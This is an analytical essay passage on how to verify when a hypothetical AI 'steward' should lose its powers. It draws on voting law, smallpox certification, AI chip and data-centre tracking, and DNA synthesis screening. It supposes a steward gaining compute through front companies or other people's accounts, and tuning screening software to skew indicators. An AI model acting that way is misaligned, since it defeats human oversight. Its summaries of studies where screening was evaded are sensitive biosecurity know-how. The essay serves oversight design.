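The US Supreme Court faced a problem of this kind in *Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* (2013). To guard against racial discrimination in voting, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and counties to get approval from federal officials or a court in Washington before changing any voting rule. This procedure was called preclearance. The original formula for coverage applied it to places that had used literacy tests or similar devices in 1964 and where less than half of the voting-age population had registered or voted that year. Congress meant preclearance to last five years but renewed it in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006, the last time until 2031. Congress last updated the formula in 1975.

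The Court struck down the formula by five votes to four, which left preclearance with nowhere to apply. Chief Justice Roberts argued for the majority that "current needs" had to justify placing such an unusual burden on only some states. In Mississippi, 6.7 per cent of Black people were registered to vote in 1965, against 69.9 per cent of white people. By 2004, the Black rate was higher than the white rate. In 2012, Black turnout exceeded white turnout in five of the six states that the Act originally covered. The Attorney General objected to 14.2 per cent of proposed changes in the first decade of preclearance, but only 0.16 per cent in the last decade before the 2006 renewal. The formula still relied on literacy tests that had been illegal nationwide for about forty years.

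Roberts agreed that discrimination still existed and that the Act deserved much of the credit for the improvement, and the ruling left Congress free to write a new formula. But Roberts rejected the argument that preclearance had to stay because it was deterring discrimination. On that theory, he wrote, the law would be "effectively immune from scrutiny", since its defenders could attribute any clean record to deterrence. This serious objection applies at least as strongly to an AI steward, because if deterrence justifies keeping the steward after ten quiet years, it will equally justify keeping it after four hundred.

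Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, described the opposite problem. If the law reduced discrimination, opponents could say that nobody needed it any more, but if discrimination remained widespread, there would be little reason to renew a law that had failed. She compared ending preclearance to "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet".

The comparison assumes there is a rainstorm, and the justices disagreed partly about that. But Ginsburg also had evidence of rain. Federal officials had made 626 objections between 1982 and 2004, compared with 490 between 1965 and 1982, and local authorities had altered or withdrawn about 800 other proposals since 1982. Roberts measured objections as a share of all proposals and found a steep fall, while Ginsburg counted them and found a rise. Both measures are objective, but whether a tripwire based on objections fired could have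 depended on which one its designers chose.

Some direct evidence also suggests that preclearance deterred discrimination. *Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Komisarchik and White, 2025) describes a 2012 experiment that tested how local election officials responded to voters' questions. The experiment found ethnic discrimination across the country, but not in the places under preclearance, even though preclearance didn't cover how officials answered questions. When other researchers ran a similar experiment after the ruling, those places no longer differed from the rest of the country.

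### What happened after the ruling

The ruling ended federal review in all the covered places at once, so researchers could compare them with places that had never been under it. Within a day, Texas announced it would enforce a voter identification law that federal reviewers had held up. Komisarchik and White estimate that the ruling made formerly covered states about 44 percentage points more likely to have a photo identification law.

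The effect on voting is less clear. Komisarchik and White found no significant change in the gap between Black and white turnout up to 2020. In *Disparate Racial Impacts of Shelby County v. Holder on Voter Turnout*, Billings, Braun and colleagues (2022) studied only people already registered to vote in the fully covered southern and southwestern states and their neighbours. They found that Black turnout fell by about 1 percentage point relative to white turnout by 2018, with larger effects in counties with more Black and Hispanic residents.

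Studies that run to 2022 find a larger effect. The Brennan Center's *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout, 2008–2022* (2024) estimates that the gap between white and Black turnout in formerly covered areas was about 5 points wider in 2022 than it would have been with preclearance, and that the effect had grown over time. Morris and Miller's *How the Supreme Court Exploded the Racial Turnout Gap* (2025) reports that the gap between white and nonwhite turnout grew twice as fast in formerly covered counties as in similar counties elsewhere. Both analyses use nearly a billion voter records, and Morris has also written for the Brennan Center, so they probably shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

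On balance, the ruling probably widened the gap, but so slowly that people who checked after five or seven years could reasonably have concluded that little had happened. Komisarchik and White suggest that the early effects were modest partly because the most effective tools for keeping people from voting, such as literacy tests, are still illegal.

Turnout was a poor indicator for the majority to rely on because both preclearance and the candidates affected it. The Brennan Center attributes the narrow gap in 2012 largely to Barack Obama's candidacy. A tripwire set to fire when Black turnout matched white turnout might therefore have ended preclearance because of who was on the ballot. The record of blocked proposals was more informative. Morris and Miller found that ending preclearance had especially large effects in counties where federal officials had previously blocked a change.

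### How people knew that smallpox was gone

In May 1980 the World Health Assembly accepted that smallpox had been eradicated, which meant that countries could stop routine vaccination. Health officials were right to end this protection because no cases were appearing, though at first the decision looks like the umbrella mistake, since the absence of smallpox might just have meant that the vaccine was working.

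*The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of the World Health Organization's history of the campaign, explains why the inference was sound. Smallpox passed directly from person to person. No animal carried it, it didn't lie dormant in people who had recovered, and infections without symptoms were rare and didn't spread. The virus could therefore survive in nature only through an unbroken chain of visibly sick people. Once the chain broke, there was no threat left for vaccination to hold back, whereas a terrorist whom a steward deters can wait ten years and try again.

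Officials looked for any sign that smallpox was still circulating, instead of waiting for deaths to reach zero. A 1962 definition of eradication required three years without a case, counted from the end of a satisfactory vaccination programme. The later definition required at least two years of active surveillance, counted from the last known case. The two-year period was arbitrary, according to the history of the campaign, but experience supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, outbreaks came to light after people thought transmission had stopped, but always within 10 to 34 weeks, well under two years.

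Two years without a reported case would have meant little if nobody had been looking, so the searchers had to show that they could find smallpox if it was there. One method was to examine children's faces for pockmarks. In western Africa, some older children had caught smallpox while it was still common, so a team that found no scarred children had probably searched badly. The age of the youngest scarred child also indicated when the disease had last been present. Health services in the region had noticed outbreaks of Lassa fever and Ebola within a year, which was further evidence that they wouldn't have missed smallpox for long.

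The World Health Organization also wanted the final judgement to come from international commissions that were independent of both the country in question and the organisation itself, which had an interest in declaring success. The first commission, for South America, fell short. At Brazil's insistence its chairman was a Brazilian health official, and it examined the records rather superficially. It then recommended that vaccination continue anyway. For Indonesia, the organisers invited members from Australia and Malaysia, which would be in danger if Indonesia was wrong. Both members arrived doubtful, which pleased the organisers because a converted sceptic would be more convincing to everyone else. An Indonesian official told the commission to "go anywhere, with anyone, and make any inquiries". Even so, the commissions depended heavily on records that national authorities had compiled, and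 could only test their quality by sampling.

The certificate used a definition of eradication that covered only natural transmission, because the organisation considered it impracticable to verify that every laboratory freezer in the world was free of smallpox. Laboratories still held the virus, and a 1978 outbreak in Birmingham, England, was linked to research there. An AI steward might be guarding mainly against people who possess something dangerous and can choose when to use it, a risk that this definition left out.

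### Measuring the source of the danger

An indicator for ending a mandate should measure the source of the danger rather than the harm. The steward's job is to keep the harm low, so the harm will be low whether or not the mandate is still necessary. The source may remain visible while the steward is in place. If the fear is an engineered pandemic, for example, people would do better to count the groups that could make the pathogen than the deaths from one.

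A proposed indicator is useless for deciding when to end the mandate if it would read the same whether the danger has gone or the danger persists and the steward is doing its job perfectly.

A count of AI incidents does badly on this test. Finke considers it as a condition for relaxing limits on AI development. One existing database recorded 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Finke regards even a fall to zero as weak evidence, because the count would cover only the AI systems that the agreement allowed and could be a poor guide to what would happen with the more powerful systems that it prevented.

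An indicator that measures the source of a danger, such as the ability to build a weapon, can stay high in a fairly safe world, because groups with that ability may never want to use it. The indicator may also never fall, because people can't eradicate knowledge as they eradicated smallpox in nature. If Bostrom's "easy nukes" existed, the recipe would be permanent. For a danger like that, the indicator would also have to measure defences that didn't depend on the steward, or the steward would stay in power forever.

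### Lifting the guard as a test

Someone under an umbrella can check whether it's still raining by putting out a hand. The equivalent for a steward would be a trial relaxation, in which people lift the guard in one place or for a short time and see what happens.

The World Health Organization included a trial of this kind in its procedure for certifying that malaria had gone from an area. It required three years without evidence of transmission, the last two without general mosquito control. If mosquito control was the only reason malaria was absent, the disease had two years to reappear while health workers were still watching for it.

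After 1982, a single county could also leave preclearance if it showed, among other things, that for ten years it had not used a forbidden test, been refused approval for a change or lost a discrimination suit. The county built this record under supervision, so the record had the weakness that Ginsburg described. But releasing one county put few voters at risk, and its later behaviour would help show how much the supervision had mattered. Shelby County hadn't applied, since federal officials had recently objected to changes proposed there.

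Trials are attractive because people learn much faster without the guard. In the Bayesian example, one quiet unguarded year is as informative as about 105 quiet guarded years. But the year is informative only because a catastrophe might have happened in it. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger persists, a one-year trial carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a quiet year lowers the probability of danger only to 47 per cent. Ten quiet years would lower it to 26 per cent, but a ten-year trial carries about a 33 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 0.5 per cent if the guard stays.

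This may be acceptable when people can repair a failure. If malaria returns to a district, health workers can resume spraying. If a state passes a discriminatory voting law, voters can sue, although Komisarchik and White note that the challenge to one sweeping North Carolina law took three years. But nobody can resume protecting a civilisation that the trial has destroyed. People usually run a trial because a small failure now prevents a large one later, and that reason disappears if the smallest possible failure is the one they fear.

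Confining the trial to one region helps only if the harm would stay there. A local trial might work for a danger such as sabotage of power stations, but an engineered virus released in the trial region could spread everywhere. A rogue AI could presumably copy itself out of the region even faster.

People can also respond to a trial in ways that a virus can't. If the steward announces that it will stop watching one country for a year, attackers from elsewhere might move there, making the danger look greater than it is. More patient attackers might wait until the guard was gone for good, making the danger look smaller than it is. Finke similarly points out that AI developers who expect an agreement's limits to lapse on a fixed date could spend the final period preparing to expand. Keeping the trial secret wouldn't solve this, because attackers who believed the steward was still watching would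 still be deterred, and people would learn nothing about what would happen without that deterrence.

Relaxing safeguards in steps, as Finke proposes for the cap on AI training, is safer when the danger grows gradually. Each increase in the cap would expose the world to somewhat more capable systems, and people could stop if they saw trouble. But if the danger appears suddenly above some level of capability, every step below that level will look fine, and the record of steps without trouble will be longest just before the step that crosses it.

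The most promising kind of trial would lift only the part of the guard that discourages attempts and keep the part that stops them. In the example, if the danger persisted, attempts would return to their natural rate of 10 per cent a year, but the guard would still stop 99 per cent of them. Ten years without an attempt would then lower the probability of danger to 26 per cent. The trial would carry a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 33 per cent if the whole guard were lifted. The malaria rule worked roughly this way, suspending mosquito control but keeping the surveillance.

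This would be much harder with a powerful AI steward, because the main reason not to attempt an attack would be the near certainty that the steward would stop it. People might have to let would-be attackers believe they had a real chance of success, and then rely on the steward to make sure they failed.

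## Compute distribution as an indicator

When the fear is that somebody will build a catastrophically dangerous AI, the distribution of compute is probably the most promising indicator for ending a steward's mandate. Training a leading AI takes a very large number of specialised chips, and people can count chips more easily than they can assess intentions or ideas.

Very few companies can make leading AI chips, and a secret factory for them isn't feasible today. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines.

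The chips are also easy to notice when enough of them are in one place. The largest site in Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Its computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts, enough for a city the size of San Diego, and nearly all of that electricity becomes heat the site must remove.

Compute would reveal much less about whether an engineered pandemic was still likely. But it could help people judge how powerful a steward had become, whatever the steward was guarding against.

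### Hidden compute and the steward's share

People could measure how much compute lies outside any monitoring to gauge the danger that somebody will secretly train a dangerous AI. They could also measure what share of the world's compute the steward runs to gauge its power.

Suppose the world's compute spreads from a few giant companies to thousands of owners. This is a reason to end the steward's mandate, because the steward's share falls and people now have their own machines for the work it used to do. But it is also a reason to keep the steward, because somebody could train a dangerous AI in thousands more places, and some of the new owners may avoid registering their chips.

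A steward could reduce hidden compute to zero by taking over every chip in the world. A tripwire based only on hidden compute would then fire, but nobody else would have the machines to replace the steward or force it to leave. A tripwire based only on the steward's share of compute could end the mandate while several secret data centres were being used to train AI systems.

So people would need both numbers, and should usually end the mandate only if both are low. If the steward's share is high and the danger persists, taking chips away from the steward would make more sense than dismissing it.

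The danger from hidden compute depends on its absolute amount, because a secret cluster of 50,000 chips can train the same AI whether it holds 1 per cent of the world's compute or 0.01 per cent. The steward's compute is better measured as a share of the world's total, because its power is mostly relative to everyone else's.

### Counting chips from the factory

The usual way to count AI chips starts with the companies that sell them. For Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute, Epoch AI does roughly the following:

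1. It estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold from the revenue Nvidia reports and the average price of each type.
2. It converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed with an H100's.
3. It divides the total among the big buyers. Nvidia discloses that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts estimate each company's part.
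4. It checks the result against what the buyers spent. Analysts' figures gave Meta about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13 per cent.
5. It puts whatever is left under "Other".

The results are approximate. Most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two.

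By this method, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the total, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to track where the chips are instead of who owns them. It puts 72 per cent of the compute made available since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

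According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the "Other" category includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects, national laboratories, and businesses that buy their own chips, so being in it is not in itself suspicious. But a secret cluster would probably be counted there too, and a small accounting error could conceal it. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it hadn't properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, according to its *Changelog*.

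Real chips have also gone missing. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI's model allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

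In one suspected smuggling case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's check of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. This doesn't prove that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. But it shows that separate counts of the same goods can reveal discrepancies. Customs records allow a similar comparison. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes as consistent with smuggling.

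Chip smuggling is a discouraging precedent for a steward's mandate, because it happened even though very few factories made the chips and a government was trying to control the trade. But nobody was tracking each chip from the factory to its final building, as several proposed AI treaties would require. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such tracking to work. If it did, people would only have to search for chips sold before it began.

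Untracked chips would also soon make up only a small share of the world's computing power. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock kept growing at that rate, untracked chips that make up 5 per cent of it today would make up about 0.3 per cent in three years. They would still work, though, and would become more dangerous if AI came to need less compute.

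### Finding the buildings

Sales figures give a total but no addresses. To find the sites, analysts combine paperwork, images, electricity records and visits.

Permits are often the most detailed source. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute. The documents may give the number and capacity of the generators, along with the owner, the address and even blueprints. But plans change, and many governments don't put their permits online.

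Satellite images show what has been built. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The search can also turn up unexpected sites. While studying a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio, the analysts found new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

Satellite images can also reveal errors in official statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images with official statements for one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and finds inconsistencies between what the companies announced and what the images show. It also warns that designs vary. In hot countries, for example, the substation may be indoors. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, although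 Epoch AI says one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips.

Infrared images may show whether a site is in use. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because its chips run constantly. They doubt that ordinary satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

Electricity records provide a separate clue, since a data centre draws a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have high, steady demand. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which use as much power as a large AI data centre. A secret data centre could also generate its own electricity and never appear in a utility's records.

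Inspectors need to know which building to visit, but once inside they can determine most of what these methods leave uncertain, including the number and type of chips. Baker and colleagues add that inspections could confirm that a registered data centre has no hidden room of unregistered chips.

Public tracking of AI compute has improved quickly. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the AI compute delivered by then. The database now has 99 sites, and on 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The share it misses is therefore also rather uncertain.

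### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a data centre can get before people can no longer find it. They start from a world total of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a company and located 15 per cent.

These figures need correction. Epoch AI's total of about 20 million is in H100-equivalents, not chips, and one of Google's newer chips counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The 15 per cent figure comes from the November 2025 announcement, which compared 2.5 million H100-equivalents with a total of roughly 15 million. The same sites would make up about 12 per cent of 20.2 million. Neither error affects the main argument, but a tripwire with a numerical threshold would need accurate figures.

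The main argument is that the visible signs of a data centre fade as it shrinks.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How it looks from outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Odd for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Like a 12-metre container |

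At the largest of these sizes, the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with an array of cooling towers is suspicious.

The best direct evidence comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four sites are very few, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure depends on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

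The limit is on power and heat, so the amount of compute it allows will rise as chips become more efficient. At Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, 10 megawatts would already support about 12,000 H100-equivalents.

A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents is small by current standards, but at an assumed 40 per cent of its peak speed, it would perform 10^24 operations in about a day and a half. That is the most that the agreement proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would let anyone use to train an AI. The hypothetical tripwire mentioned earlier, of fewer than 1,000 unregistered H100-equivalents worldwide, would be far below anything that people could confirm by satellite.

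All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. They use sales figures to set a rough upper limit, and expect that people could trace most of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents to an owner. That would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, about the size of the bookkeeping error that Epoch AI corrected in April.

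A secret operator could also put a data center where satellites can't see it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, and the running cluster's heat would probably be undetectable except in shallow, calm water. Construction would be easier to spot, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and commercial ships are trackable.

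Repairs would be the biggest obstacle to hiding a data center underwater. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and common faults require somebody to unplug a part or clean it. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would more likely build underground or disguise a building on land. Underwater repairs might be less of a problem for a steward with Goertzel's army of robots.

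Koopmanschap and Barten list several other limits. They leave out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and they consider the effects of concealment very uncertain. They also don't address who would operate the controls, and assume it is someone trustworthy. If the steward operated them, people would have a good estimate of what others could hide, but not of what the steward could hide.

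### Whose program a chip is running

Even if people found every chip in the world, they might not know who was using it. Early in 2026, Elon Musk's xAI owned Colossus 1, another data centre in Memphis, and used it for its own models. By May, xAI had agreed to rent all of the data centre's roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents to a competitor, Anthropic. Satellite images would have shown the same building and cooling equipment before and after.

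OpenAI is an even better example because it owns hardly any of the chips it uses. An observer who tracked only ownership would put its share of the world's AI compute near zero, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI knows this mainly because OpenAI disclosed how much electrical power its data centres had. Estimates of who uses compute depend heavily on what the users and their suppliers choose to disclose, and they are less precise where companies disclose less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at 1.3 to 2.2 million H100-equivalents, but its range for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders can't tell how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and everything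 else.

Spending provides an independent check on compute estimates. According to news reports, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and dividing this by plausible rental prices gives roughly the same amount of compute as the estimates. Human-run cloud companies could check a steward's compute use in the same way by keeping its bills.

A bill for compute records who pays for it, but not which AI runs on it. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers, and counting this would raise OpenAI's compute total by around 25 per cent. Epoch AI considers it debatable whether this should count, since OpenAI doesn't control those machines. Similarly, if thousands of hospitals, banks and ministries ran copies of an AI steward on their own computers, the steward could be running on most of the world's compute even though humans owned every chip and paid every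 bill.

Measurements taken outside a data centre can't establish what its chips are being used for. Electricity use may show that a chip is busy, but not what it is computing. The traffic that would identify a training run stays on the data centre's internal network, and the little that leaves the building can look ordinary or stop altogether.

Inspectors inside the building would do better, but the methods proposed for AI treaties are mostly for checking whether a chip is doing something forbidden, such as a large training run. They don't reveal on whose behalf the chip is running. A steward might use only programs the treaty allows, under accounts that belong to people.

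### A tripwire at one fifth of world compute

Suppose a mandate lets the steward keep its powers only while "the steward runs less than a fifth of world compute". If its share reaches a fifth, it loses its authority over chips until human auditors have investigated.

People would first have to decide what "world compute" means. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were working if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six. A steward that ran 3 million would have 15 per cent of the chips sold, but 19 or 25 per cent of those working. Only the 25 per cent figure would trigger the tripwire, so the mandate would have to specify which figure to use.

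The rest of the claim breaks down as follows.

| What people need to know | Observation that could settle it | Does it rest on the steward's word? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many chips exist | Factory output and sales records | No, if people keep the records |
| Where they are | Permits, images, electricity records and visits | Not for large sites, but small or hidden ones may be missing |
| Who owns or rents them | Contracts, accounts and cloud bills | No, unless the steward uses front companies |
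| Which ones run the steward openly | Operators' logs and inspection of the machines | No, if people keep the logs and can read them |
| Which ones work for the steward under another name | No reliable observation | Yes |

All of these figures would also go out of date quickly. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, about 60 per cent of the world's compute at any time will be less than a year old. Quarterly counts would be safer than annual ones, because a steward that took most of the new chips could go from almost nothing to over a fifth of the world's compute in a year.

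To avoid relying on the steward's word, people could count every chip as the steward's unless they had confirmed otherwise. Today this rule would be very hard to satisfy. The 99 sites Epoch AI lists hold about 46 per cent of world compute. If inspectors visited them all and found no trace of a steward, the rule would still assign it the other 54 per cent, and the tripwire would fire at once. Even at the top of Epoch AI's interval for the sites' share, the remainder would be 21 per cent, just over the threshold.

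Governments with access to factory records and the right to enter buildings could locate far more machines than a research group that works mostly from public sources. With a complete register, inspectors could estimate the steward's share of computing power without examining every machine. A random sample of 1,600 machines, weighted by computing power, would usually give an estimate within 2 percentage points of the true share. But inspectors would have to recognise the steward's work, and a program that the steward had written and left in somebody else's account might look like any other.

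It might be better for the mandate to require that at least four-fifths of world compute be in data centres with no connection to the steward or to any network it can reach, rather than to rely on a measure of what the steward runs. Inspectors could check this by tracing cables and looking for radio equipment, without having to understand any software. They would still have to make sure that the steward hadn't installed anything before the site was cut off. The main drawback is that the steward would probably be on the internet, and most data centres are useful only when they are connected to it.

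## DNA synthesis activity as an indicator

Counting AI chips is informative because they are dangerous mainly in large numbers, but the danger of synthetic DNA depends almost entirely on its sequence. A laboratory that orders the genome of a harmless virus receives about as much DNA as one that orders a deadly virus of the same size, and neither order would stand out among a large provider's daily orders. To judge whether an engineered pandemic is still likely, people would need to know which sequences laboratories are making, which satellites can't detect.

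DNA synthesis means building a DNA molecule from a sequence stored on a computer, without a natural sample to copy. Many laboratories order their DNA from a commercial provider, which ships it within days. Others own a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that prints DNA on the premises. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that researchers still regard synthesis as the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse, because it turns a digital design into physical genetic material.

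### Who holds the records

A careful provider checks an order in two ways. Sequence screening compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", which come mostly from known pathogens and toxins. Customer screening checks who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. According to *Beyond sequence similarity*, sequence screening in practice can rule out only known dangers and their close variants. An order that passes could still be dangerous in a way nobody has catalogued.

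| What people could observe | Who holds the record |
| --- | --- |
| Orders to commercial providers | Each provider, for its own customers |
| Flagged orders and customer checks | Providers, screening companies and sometimes the police |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Manufacturers know what they sold, and owners know what they printed |
| Genetic traces in sewage | Public health agencies and research laboratories |

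No public total seems to exist for any of the first three. The nearest figure is a market-share estimate by Mehta and Hopkins, who put American buyers at 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, depending on which products they count. The estimate does not show what the buyers ordered.

Sewage is the only source in the table that doesn't rely on anyone in the DNA trade. A laboratory can sequence the genetic material in a sample and look for viruses that people in the area are shedding. But the method can't detect DNA that stays in a test tube, and it usually detects a pathogen only once it has begun to infect people, so finding no pathogen in sewage is as ambiguous as a quiet decade.

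A clean result also depends on how many genetic fragments the laboratory reads. If a virus contributes one in every 100 million fragments in a sample, a laboratory that reads a billion will see it about ten times, while one that reads 10 million will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), treats COVID-19 as a stress test of existing biological monitoring and aims to diagnose its failures. People could run smaller stress tests by secretly adding harmless, recognisable DNA to the sewage and checking whether the laboratory reports it.

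### Why volume and flagged orders mislead

A tripwire could use the volume of DNA synthesis, the number of orders that screening flags, or the share of secret test orders that screening catches.

The total volume of DNA synthesized is the weakest of these indicators. It rises when synthesis gets cheaper or a drug company starts a big project, and falls when research budgets shrink. Making one dangerous virus takes so little DNA that it would not visibly change the total.

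The number of flagged orders sounds more relevant, but it mixes several quantities:

flagged orders = (attempts × share sent to screened providers × catch rate) + (legitimate orders × false-alarm rate)

A low number might therefore mean that few people are trying to buy dangerous DNA, that the screening is weak, or that the people who pose a risk have bought benchtop machines.

False alarms can hide changes in the number of real attempts. Suppose providers receive a million legitimate orders a year and wrongly flag one in a thousand. They will flag 1,000 harmless orders, and ten real attempts would bring the total to 1,010 at most. If a software update then cuts false alarms by a tenth, the total falls by 100, although the danger hasn't changed. This is a realistic worry. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026) describes an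 evaluation of BLAST, a widely used program for comparing sequences, in which about 34 per cent of results wrongly indicated a sequence of concern.

A steward that ran the screening software could raise or lower the count by adjusting the software's sensitivity. It could justify lowering the sensitivity as a way to spare researchers false alarms, and raising it as a precaution.

### Ordering pieces of the 1918 influenza virus

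The share of test orders that screening catches avoids most of these problems, because the testers know how many dangerous orders they sent. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) ran the best-known test of this kind, reported in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*. They placed orders with 38 providers for fragments related to the toxin ricin and to the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. They disguised the orders only lightly, and any provider that followed the American government's screening guidance could have recognised them.

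The buyer used a pseudonym, had no publications in molecular biology, and gave the address of a nonprofit that had an office but no laboratory. Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate that the FBI had approved the test. The researchers never made the virus, but used harmless equivalents to check that the pieces would have fitted together.

Of the 38 providers, 36 shipped fragments. Only one of them asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work, and it asked because it had noticed the ricin. It shipped the influenza fragments without comment. After the FBI had reportedly spoken to the providers about the results, the researchers sent undisguised influenza orders to eight American firms, and all eight shipped them.

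None of the orders led a provider to notify the police, so a tripwire that counted providers' reports to the police would have recorded zero while someone bought enough fragments to make the virus several times over.

The test doesn't establish why the providers shipped. Selling the fragments was legal, and several members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen, said they had recognised the sequences and sent them anyway. They said they would lose customers if they held up legal orders, and no provider could see what the others were shipping. So a "miss" could mean that the software failed, or that it worked and the provider overruled it for commercial reasons.

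The consortium called the study misleading. According to the review *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the consortium replied that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that its members had screened correctly. This reply is hard to reconcile with Edison and colleagues' account of the pseudonym and the nonprofit. Even if the consortium is right about its members, they were only 12 of the 36 companies that shipped. The other 24 were among the 25 non-members tested.

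The result also covers only screening as it stood in October 2023, according to an account published by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC). Edison and colleagues tested no Chinese providers, which they say have about 40 per cent of the world market. They also acknowledge that making an infectious virus takes further skill, and that the 1918 strain probably wouldn't cause a pandemic now because many people have some immunity from related strains.

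### Testing the screening software against AI

A second test examined the software alone. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft asked whether AI protein-design tools could rewrite a known toxin so that screening software no longer recognised it. They used open-source tools to generate thousands of variants of ricin and worked with two large DNA providers to test them against existing filters. The variants got through, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

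Horvitz and Wittmann then brought in the makers of screening software. The resulting study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), extended the test to other dangerous proteins and found that existing tools could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. Over ten months the group developed a patch and distributed it to DNA synthesis companies around the world. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the patched tools caught an average of 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work.

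"Most likely to work" is a prediction, because the experiment took place entirely in computer simulation and nobody made the toxins, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The 97 per cent also leaves out variants that the computer judged less likely to be dangerous. That seems sensible, but it means the score depends on another piece of software.

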